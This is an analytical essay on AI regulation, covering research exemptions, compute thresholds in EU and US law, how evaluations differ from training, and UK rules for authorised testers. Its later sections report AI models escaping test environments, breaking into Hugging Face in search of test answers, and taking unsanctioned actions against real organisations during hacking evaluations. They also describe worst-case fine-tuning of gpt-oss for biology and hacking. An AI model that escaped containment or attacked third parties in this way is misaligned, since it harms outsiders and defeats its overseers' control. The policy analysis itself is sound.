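Wernick and Meding consider the main objections to their view, which are that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science, and that the Act counts something as on the market only if it is supplied as part of "a commercial activity", which a university's upload doesn't look like. They reply that commercial activity has a broad meaning in EU product law and can include non-profit bodies, depending on the case. However, the Commission's general guide to product rules excuses occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. A court might well treat a doctoral student's upload the same way, though a laboratory that released models every month would be in a weaker position.

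Some writers warn that in-house research on prohibited systems, such as some kinds of emotion recognition, could break the law. This seems too strong for research that meets the conditions of Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, which exempts a qualifying system from the whole Act, including its prohibitions. The warning is sound for a team that publishes its system.

One proposal for researchers relies on stated purpose. A team should publish the model rather than a complete system, state that it is solely for scientific research and not for high-risk uses, limit access to research, and make anyone who downloads it agree that another use would change its purpose. Under Article 25, whoever turned it into a high-risk system would become the provider. The proposal acknowledges that companies shouldn't be able to use the same disclaimer to escape their duties, but the words on the download page would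 be identical, so regulators would have to look at who published the model and what they did next.

Publicly funded projects often have to share their results with industry or take on a company as a partner, as Meszaros and colleagues note, and either could mean that research is no longer their "sole" purpose. Strict enforcement might also persuade researchers to work in countries with looser rules. Bizzaro and Napolitano compare the Act to the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. They think the GDPR's special rules for research have mostly produced paperwork, particularly for small institutions, and they want detailed guidelines and predictable safe harbours.

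Regulators have since tried to clarify the GDPR's version. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has named six signs of genuine scientific research:

- a methodical approach, with a research plan;
- respect for the ethical standards of the field;
- results that others can check, normally through peer review;
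- researchers who are free to make their own scientific choices;
- an aim of contributing to general knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to add something new.

If an organisation shows all six signs, its work is presumed to be scientific research. An organisation that lacks one has to explain why its work still qualifies. Most of the signs concern conduct, so an inspector can look for them. A company can qualify even if it also has commercial aims. The AI Act could use this list to decide what counts as scientific, but its "sole purpose" condition would still exclude many projects that the Board accepts.

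### Safety research during a halt

People who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI face a similar problem of definition. They usually want safety research to continue, because its success would allow the halt to end. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for developers to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, safe and interpretable, among other things. But a more accurate model is also more capable, so a strict halt would prevent some of the research the letter recommended.

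The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both training and research.

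The limits on training are activity tests. The coalition would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. One A100 chip would need about a year at its rated speed to reach the lower limit, so a lot of academic work would fall below it. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, at about 5 × 10^24, would both have exceeded the upper limit. A safety team could study existing models but could not train a new one on that scale.

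Algorithms also improve, so a model trained with 10^24 operations a few years from now could be much more capable than one trained with as many today. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a treaty that would limit training and also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or endangers the coalition's ability to verify compliance. A Research Controls division would decide which work falls into these categories. Verifying the training limits would rely on monitoring chips, but someone can develop a better algorithm with few chips, so inspectors would also interview researchers and listen to whistleblowers.

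Under this approach, the law defines the research it forbids rather than the research it permits. Scientists would not have to prove a good motive, and claiming one would not exempt them. A safety researcher who found a much cheaper way to train models would speed progress towards superintelligence, just as a commercial engineer would. This is closer to an effect test than a purpose test, but the division must predict the effect before anyone does the work.

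The strongest argument for the approach is that it removes the reward for falsely labeling research as safety work. Its weakness is that it depends on predicting what research will lead to. Working out how a model stores facts, for example, may make it easier both to detect when the model is lying and to train a better one. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until researchers have solved the critical problems in controlling advanced AI, possibly for decades. The division could prolong the halt indefinitely if it banned everything that might advance both safety and capabilities, but if it allowed too much, the research could slowly defeat the halt.

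### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far safety can be separated from general ability, as measured by benchmarks. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress in safety. For example, a company might advertise a larger model's higher score on a safety benchmark even if it did no work specifically on safety.

The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. They put results from a dozen standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.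 The figure is 100% for identical rankings and about zero for unrelated ones. If two rankings of five models were the same except that first and second swapped places, and so did fourth and fifth, the figure would be 80%.

Two benchmarks that developers used to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, came close to that:

| Alignment benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
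|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (another model grades conversations) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (people vote for the better of two answers) | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. So MT-Bench was about as close to a measure of general ability as a typical capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined tracked capability closely, and some did not. They also found it hard to predict which ones would.

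Some of this is unsurprising, because people prefer answers from clever models, and few safety researchers today would treat users' preference for a model's answers as evidence that it is safe. The models are also old, with Llama 3 among the strongest. More importantly, the correlations are across finished models. They show that more capable models score better on many safety benchmarks, but not whether safety research makes models more capable, which an official enforcing a halt would need to know.

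The results are still a reason for regulators not to accept a higher safety score as proof of safety research, because a company could then earn the exemption by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues recommend that the creators of new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and a regulator could use only the benchmarks where the correlation is low. They treat correlations below 40% as low, though they caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

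A regulator could also ask developers to measure both safety and capability before and after a project. A team that made its model much harder to trick, without improving its mathematics or coding, would have a good claim to an exemption. The results would come only after the work was finished, so they could help a regulator decide whether to renew a permit or let a team publish, but not whether to allow the first experiment. It is also hard to predict which benchmarks track capability, so a body like the Research Controls division would probably sometimes misjudge projects it had to classify in advance.

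## Counting the computation used in training

A government can count the computation used to train a model even if it can't predict where research will lead. Several laws on advanced AI use this count to decide which models, and therefore which companies, they cover.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, use a threshold of 10^26. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the AEI think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

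In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold partly served as a purpose test. A fairly small model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen, and officials could identify it by its training data without having to know whether the laboratory wanted to make a vaccine or a weapon.

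| Rule | Line (operations) | Main consequences for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model. With revenue above $500 million a year, also publish a safety framework and assess the risks of internal use |
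| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Similar to California's |
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Report training plans, security measures and test results |

### The case for counting

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for a first sorting of models. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which can do more damage. Training compute is also a single number that a company can calculate easily. Because computation on this scale is expensive, the rule mostly does not apply to small firms and universities. A developer who cuts computation to escape the rule will usually end up with a weaker model, which roughly serves the regulator's aim.

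Another advantage of counting computation is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before a large run, because it has to reserve thousands of chips in advance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the AI Act, a developer should estimate the total before pre-training begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. This rule does depend on the company's intent, but only on how much computation it plans to use, which will be evident from its chip orders.

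Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the count only to choose which models to examine, and to base the required safeguards on the examination. The AI Act largely follows this pattern, because a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it lacks "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, since the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk rather than as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

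### Two formulas

The European Commission offers developers two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the most operations each chip can perform per second, and U the average share of that maximum they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

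The second formula starts from the model and works for most large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, here meaning the weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The computer uses two to multiply by the weight and add the result, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight.

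Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is 63% of the EU's threshold. The hardware formula should give a similar answer. With the H100 figures above, the run would take about 3.5 million chip-hours, or 8,000 chips for 18 days. The two methods can give different results, though, because chips do some work that the Commission doesn't count, such as recomputing intermediate results that developers often discard to save memory.

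An estimate only has to be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30%. A developer who reports 6.3 × 10^24 is therefore below the threshold, since the true figure should be no more than about 8.2 × 10^24. But if a developer honestly estimates 8 × 10^24, the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The allowance is sensible for a forecast, but it makes an apparently exact test imprecise near the threshold and gives developers there a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible estimates. Developers must document their assumptions, so an inspector could at least see which choices lowered the total.

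The Commission published the guidelines in July 2025 and appears not to have revised them by early December 2026. It can also change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), experts and EU governments had urged it to do so by April, but it hadn't committed to an update.

### Purpose inside the count

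Someone must decide which operations to count before applying the formulas. Recital 111 of the AI Act makes this choice depend partly on purpose, because it counts activities "intended to enhance" a model's capabilities, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that a model writes).

The European Commission's guidelines mostly use a test of cause. As a general rule, developers should count all computation that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities. This is easier to check than intent, because an inspector can trace which files were used in training. If the model learned from a batch of text, the computation that produced the text counts, whatever its purpose. But the guidelines also let developers leave out some computation, and several of these exclusions depend on what the work was for.

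Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model spends another 5 × 10^24 operations having it write text:

| What the developer does with the text | Does the computation count? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on it and keeps it private | Yes | 1.13 × 10^25 |
| Trains the model on the best tenth and discards the rest | Yes, including the discarded text | 1.13 × 10^25 |
| Makes it public, then trains on it | No | 6.3 × 10^24 |
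| Grades it to find out what the model can do | No | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Discards all of it because the experiment failed | No | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The first two developers cross the threshold and the other three don't, although all five may have run the same program on the same chips. The exclusion for evaluations also covers red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. There is a good policy reason for this, since a developer near the threshold could otherwise avoid new duties by testing less.

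The exclusion for public data is harder to defend as a measure of capability, since the model learns as much from the text whether or not it is public. The Commission excludes this data for the practical reason that, once it is public, nobody may be able to tell it from the rest of the internet. Few companies would give their rivals training data that took 5 × 10^24 operations to generate just to avoid paperwork, but a developer that would publish its data anyway would benefit from the exclusion without changing its plans.

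A developer might also evaluate its model in March and decide in May to train on the best answers. The computation used in the evaluation would then have contributed to the model's capabilities and would count toward the total, so the developer might cross the threshold two months after the evaluation. For reasons like this, developers below the threshold have to keep monitoring their total.

In this example, the amount of computation would give an inspector a clue. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 5 × 10^24 operations would produce roughly 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as much text as the model's training set. It's hard to imagine an evaluation that needs so much. As with Japan's whale catches, the stated aim would not explain the scale. The clue disappears when the disputed amount is small. A developer at 9.8 × 10^24 operations could cross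 the line with another 3 × 10^23, and an evaluation programme of that size is easier to believe.

### Students, mergers and updates

The rules for distillation also favour some routes to the same ability over others. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the computation used to generate private text for the student model, but not the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^25 operations. Generating 2 trillion tokens with it takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The student's total is 3.4 × 10^24, about a third of the EU's threshold, although some of its ability comes from a training run that used nearly five times the threshold.

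This may not matter if the teacher is also on the market, because its developer then already has the duties for systemic risk. It matters more if the company sells only the student and keeps the teacher for internal use, which may fall outside the Act. New York's legislature addressed this problem in the RAISE Act, which, as first passed in 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

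Other obvious ways to divide a run don't work. A company that trained two models at 6 × 10^24 operations each and then combined their weights would have to count both runs. A developer also can't reset the count by calling an update a new model, because the European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. If the developer in the example kept training its released model with another 10^24 operations a month, the total would pass 10^25 in the fourth month. This is in some tension with recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment", and a developer could argue that later training doesn't count towards the presumption. A different company that modifies the model generally takes on the duties only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited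 GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

California's SB 53 avoids some of these questions with a less detailed definition. It counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) or other material modification. The definition doesn't use the word "intended", so it is closer to a pure activity test. But it also doesn't specify how to treat synthetic data, so two developers could honestly report different totals for the same model.

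### Narrow models above a line

The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and the European Commission also uses a computation count to help decide which models are general-purpose. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. One exception the Commission gives is a model trained with 10^24 operations specifically to transcribe speech. This model meets both criteria, but it isn't general-purpose if transcribing speech is all it can do competently. The Commission treats models that only compose songs or repair damaged pictures the same way.

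In these examples, the exception depends on what the model can do, although "trained specifically for" sounds like a purpose test. This makes the exception safer, because it wouldn't cover a transcription model that could also write software, even if its developer intended it only for transcription. Similarly, a model trained with less than 10^23 floating-point operations still counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

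Purpose influenced where the Commission set this threshold. Its consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that some of the models it had used as reference points were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research. A university therefore benefits from the higher threshold without having to claim an exemption or prove what its research is for, but a company with a commercial model of the same size benefits too.

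### Too low and too high at once

Critics attack compute thresholds from both sides. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress that would class models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months.

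The opposite complaint is that dangerous models may never reach the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from each operation. If the number of operations needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in two years, and the rule would not cover the new model. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the world when it appeared in January 2025, was already below the EU's threshold.

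Both complaints can be right. Chips get cheaper, so more companies can afford 10^25 operations, and methods improve, so fewer operations produce a worrying model. Raising the threshold would address Sacks's complaint but let more worrying models fall below it, while lowering it would have the opposite effects.

Anthropic's own figures support the second complaint. In early 2025 the company told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and many took far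 fewer. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post calls this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying computation.

Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would also exceed the EU's threshold, though not California's. The figures are the biggest problem for the American state laws, since a company could sell a model near the frontier without having to report on it to California. SB 53 at least requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year.

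Regulators also miss the computation used to run a model. The Commission's guidelines don't count ordinary use. A user can let a model work on a problem for longer, or have it try a thousand times and keep the best attempt. For the 70-billion-parameter model, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^15 operations, and a thousand attempts take 1.4 × 10^18. That is less than a millionth of what training took, so counting it would barely change the total. Yet the extra attempts may be what lets the model find a software flaw.

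### Measuring the model's ability instead

One reply is to measure ability directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits partly based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an article in the AI newsletter thezvi, quotes a staff member at the evaluator METR who called this "directionally much better than just compute", because much recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently.

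Kaplan supports sharing the figures but doubts that loss can serve as a limit by itself, because reinforcement learning makes models more capable without changing it. OpenAI's older models illustrate the problem, in figures that IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reproduces from the article. The right-hand column is an index that combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
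|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Developers might also respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can train a model to maximize its score in unintended ways. thezvi points out that companies that use different data, or divide text into tokens differently, get different losses for reasons unrelated to ability.

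Counting computation does better here, because the total includes operations used for reinforcement learning. It still wouldn't rank the models correctly, but a regulator would notice that a company had done a lot of extra training. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including tests of the finished model and of its ability to evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the company, and a delay before the company uses a new model to develop its successor. The delay would need a purpose test, since it restricts one internal use of the model but not others.

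### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the threshold for models with one for companies. Their sample statute sets it at $1 billion of yearly spending on AI research and development. They reason that much of the danger comes from how a developer behaves overall, including how it protects its weights, uses models internally and chooses its research goals. A company that spends $1 billion a year remains covered even if each new model takes fewer operations to train than the last. Nobody has to decide which model a batch of synthetic text belongs to. A company also can't escape by training five models at 6.3 × 10^24 operations each instead of one large model.

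However, the rule misses a small company with a very efficient model. It also reintroduces a purpose test, because "research and development" is a category of spending defined by what the money is for. The British tax authority has found that firms often get this category wrong. Those firms have an incentive to describe other spending as research, whereas AI companies would have an incentive to describe research as something else. A developer might book its chips as equipment for serving customers, and since the same chips can do both jobs, an auditor would have to find out how the company divided their time. Misclassification is a serious problem only for companies near the spending threshold, since a company that spends $10 billion on AI research can't plausibly hide nine-tenths of it.

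SB 53 combines a computation threshold with a revenue threshold but doesn't get the full benefit of either. The $500 million revenue test adds duties only for companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If efficient methods kept all of a company's models below that number, its revenue wouldn't matter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

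California's governor now wants to go further. In November 2026 a panel of experts recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and be able to cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

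A rule like that would count the operations that training thresholds ignore. But whether an operation counted would depend on its purpose, because a coding assistant does much the same arithmetic whether an engineer is improving a training method or a billing page. The company could estimate how much of the computation went to improving training methods from which teams use the assistant and which files it edits, but the state would mostly have to trust that estimate.

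### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test models itself, require changes, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

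The powers arrived in the same summer as several break-ins by AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems in search of test answers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real organisations during cyber-security evaluations, because a mistake had left the supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). These incidents occurred during evaluations, which the Commission leaves out of the compute count. That fits the count's purpose, which is only to decide which models carry extra duties, not to measure how dangerous a given hour of computing is. But the incidents show how little the count reveals about what a developer is doing from day to day.

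The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, one of its vice-presidents, reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks on compliance.

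Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, so the threshold already affects what each developer has to explain. None of these accounts mentions a dispute about how a developer counted. The guidelines' exclusions therefore remain untested, and the Commission isn't bound to defend them in their current form.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. The Commission appears not to have fined anyone or recalled a model under these powers by early December. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at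 the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security to expect more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year.

The AI Office's whistleblower channel may be the most useful of the new tools in a dispute about the count. An engineer can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Commission could test a finished model thoroughly without learning whether a batch of 5 × 10^24 operations had been an evaluation or had produced training data. The engineer who ran the batch would know, and might still have the files.

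## Telling an evaluation from a training run

The engineer who ran a computation usually knows whether it was an evaluation. Sometimes an evaluation is also a training run, because the testers train a more dangerous model in order to measure it. This is the hardest case for a purpose test, because a careful tester and a reckless developer can end up with nearly the same model.

### Making the dangerous version on purpose

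Elicitation is evaluators' term for bringing out everything a model can do. Asking a model questions is often not enough. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the ordinary model scored zero on one written biology test because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to stop refusing and to get better at biology outscored human experts on the same test.

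Before deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss, which anyone could then download and fine-tune, OpenAI tried to build the most harmful version an attacker could make. It assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. It fine-tuned one copy for biology and another for hacking.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss with o3, a stronger model with private weights that it had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger. Overall, the copies did worse than o3 on OpenAI's own tests. On four biology tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the biology copy did about as well as o3 on average. Overall, it was at most slightly better than models that other developers had already published. That comparison was biased toward making gpt-oss look more dangerous, because OpenAI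 had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the copies had not reached the High level. OpenAI published gpt-oss but not the fine-tuned copies.

If a copy had reached that level, OpenAI could have found out only by creating it. A law against making such a model, with no exception for tests, would have penalised OpenAI for checking. It would not have penalised a company that published its model's weights without checking, even if one fine-tuning run could have made that model just as dangerous.

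The evidence for OpenAI's purpose is unusually good. The company ran the tests to inform a particular decision, described the attacker it had in mind, and published the comparisons. But most of this evidence would have been hard to see during the run. An inspector who arrived halfway through would have seen staff using the company's most effective training techniques to make a model better at hacking.

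Withholding a model is also a weaker safeguard than deleting it, because someone could steal the copy the company keeps or another team could find a use for it.

### How a test becomes training

Many hacking exercises hide a piece of text that only a successful intruder can find, so a computer can score the attempts. The exercises, the model's attempts and the scoring can be identical in an evaluation and in reinforcement learning. The difference is that an evaluation records the score, while reinforcement learning uses it to adjust the model's weights.

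*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how easily the same exercises can be used for evaluation and for training. OpenAI had used a collection of public hacking challenges to evaluate o3. For the worst-case study, it trained the hacking copy on the high-school and college challenges and some with no assigned level, and kept the professional ones for the final measurement. It used another public benchmark to decide when to stop training. The biology copy was trained partly on published question sets that other researchers had written to measure what models know.

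The benchmark used to decide when to stop training is hard to classify, because it never changed a weight but helped to determine which weights OpenAI kept. Choosing a model this way can also inflate its test score. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 100 exercises each, and every version can solve half of all exercises. Luck will typically move a score by about five points, and the best of the 20 will score about 59 on average. If the developer keeps that version, its score overstates its ability.

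Developers also change their models in response to test results, which is largely why they test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1, a Claude model, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of the simulations in an Anthropic assessment, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. If a developer trained a model on the same simulations it later used for grading, a fall like this would be weaker evidence of better behaviour elsewhere.

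A law that banned all such feedback would stop developers from fixing the faults they find. A narrower law could ban, for example, using the worst-case copy's weights or outputs to build a product, while letting the company learn from the results. An inspector could check this by tracing files, without having to establish anyone's aims.

### A crime with a purpose defence

The UK has had to work out how to protect testers whose work might otherwise be a serious crime. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing", which can be a computer program, for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence covers building such a system, whereas the EU's ban applies only once someone supplies or uses one.

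The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes the target as AI models "optimised" to create this material. The developer of a general image model probably doesn't commit the offence, even if criminals can misuse the model, because the developer didn't make it for that use. A tester who fine-tuned the model to find out how badly criminals could misuse it might well commit the offence, because the tester would have adapted it.

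The Act gives such a tester a defence based on purpose if they can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies and people working for Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator.

The strongest case for a purpose defence is that anyone can use it, including a university researcher or a small charity, without first persuading an official that the work is worthwhile. Its weakness is that the tester has to prove it after being charged. Few company lawyers would approve a test that their colleagues might have to justify in a criminal court. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explained that companies were legally blocked, or faced "significant legal risk", if they tested whether a model could produce such images. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

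### Authorised testers

The government responded in sections 111 and 112 by letting the Secretary of State authorise particular people to test. Regulations can give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including the new one and the older offence of possessing indecent photographs of children. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, let the Secretary of State suspend or withdraw it, and charge testers for the scheme's running costs. They can also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. The Home Office wanted the power to create this offence in case an authorised tester seriously failed to follow the safety rules.

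The government proposed the scheme in November 2025, and MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) named the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, as a possible tester. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that only some provisions took effect on 29 June. These included the power to protect testers, while the section 72 offence still had no starting date in late August. The power alone protects nobody, because Parliament must approve the regulations before the Secretary of State can authorise anyone under them.

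The Act leaves the conditions to the regulations or the Secretary of State, and the Home Office expected them to be mostly technical. They could include using isolated computers, limiting access to a short list of people, and setting a date for deleting the adapted model and everything it produced. An inspector can check each of these without asking why the tester did the work.

Purpose still matters in the scheme, because the Act defines testing as work done "for the purposes of" investigating whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it. But an official considers the tester's purpose once, before the work starts, and can withdraw permission later. This is much easier than judging the purpose of every run. It also partly answers the objection that a dishonest developer will call its work a test, because the label has no effect without an authorisation.

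People whom the Secretary of State doesn't authorise, such as an independent researcher who finds a fault by accident, still have to rely on the purpose defence. The list of offences also omits section 99, which has been in force since June and makes it a crime to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images of adults. An authorised tester who adapted a model to measure its ability to generate such images would need one of section 99's own defences, such as preventing crime, unless the Secretary of State extended the list.

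Authorisation suits child abuse material because no lawful business wants a model that can make it, so few people will ever need permission. Security companies, however, build models with the same hacking skills as the worst-case copy of gpt-oss and sell them to customers. A similar scheme for hacking would either cover a large industry or need an exception for commercial products, and a developer could then claim the exception.

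### When the test involves real people

A law can also focus less on the tester and more on the people who might be affected. The EU AI Act exempts work before release, but the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, which takes place outside a laboratory or simulation. A company can try its hiring software on invented applicants without complying with the Act. Once it uses real applicants, someone might miss out on a job because of a mistake, whatever the company calls the exercise.

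For systems on the Act's Annex III list, which includes hiring tools, Article 60 sets out how a provider can run such a test before release. The provider needs the national authority's approval for a test plan. Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The provider has to report serious incidents and remains liable for any damage under ordinary law. If the provider meets the conditions, the test doesn't count as putting the system into service.

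Of the three treatments, this one is the most attractive to an outsider, because it protects people according to their exposure to the test. It also leaves laboratories alone as long as their work stays internal.

The EU AI Act's rules on real-world testing depend on the tester knowing where the test will happen. The Act defines such testing as testing a system "for its intended purpose" to gather data and check compliance. On a literal reading, an experiment that a company meant to keep in a simulation doesn't become a real-world test when it accidentally reaches the public. A court might instead give "real-world testing" its ordinary meaning, but Article 60 would still offer little help with a hacking evaluation, since hacking tools aren't on the Annex III list.

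### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 a hacking evaluation did reach the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks. It told AI agents to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to measure the models' full capabilities.

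In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
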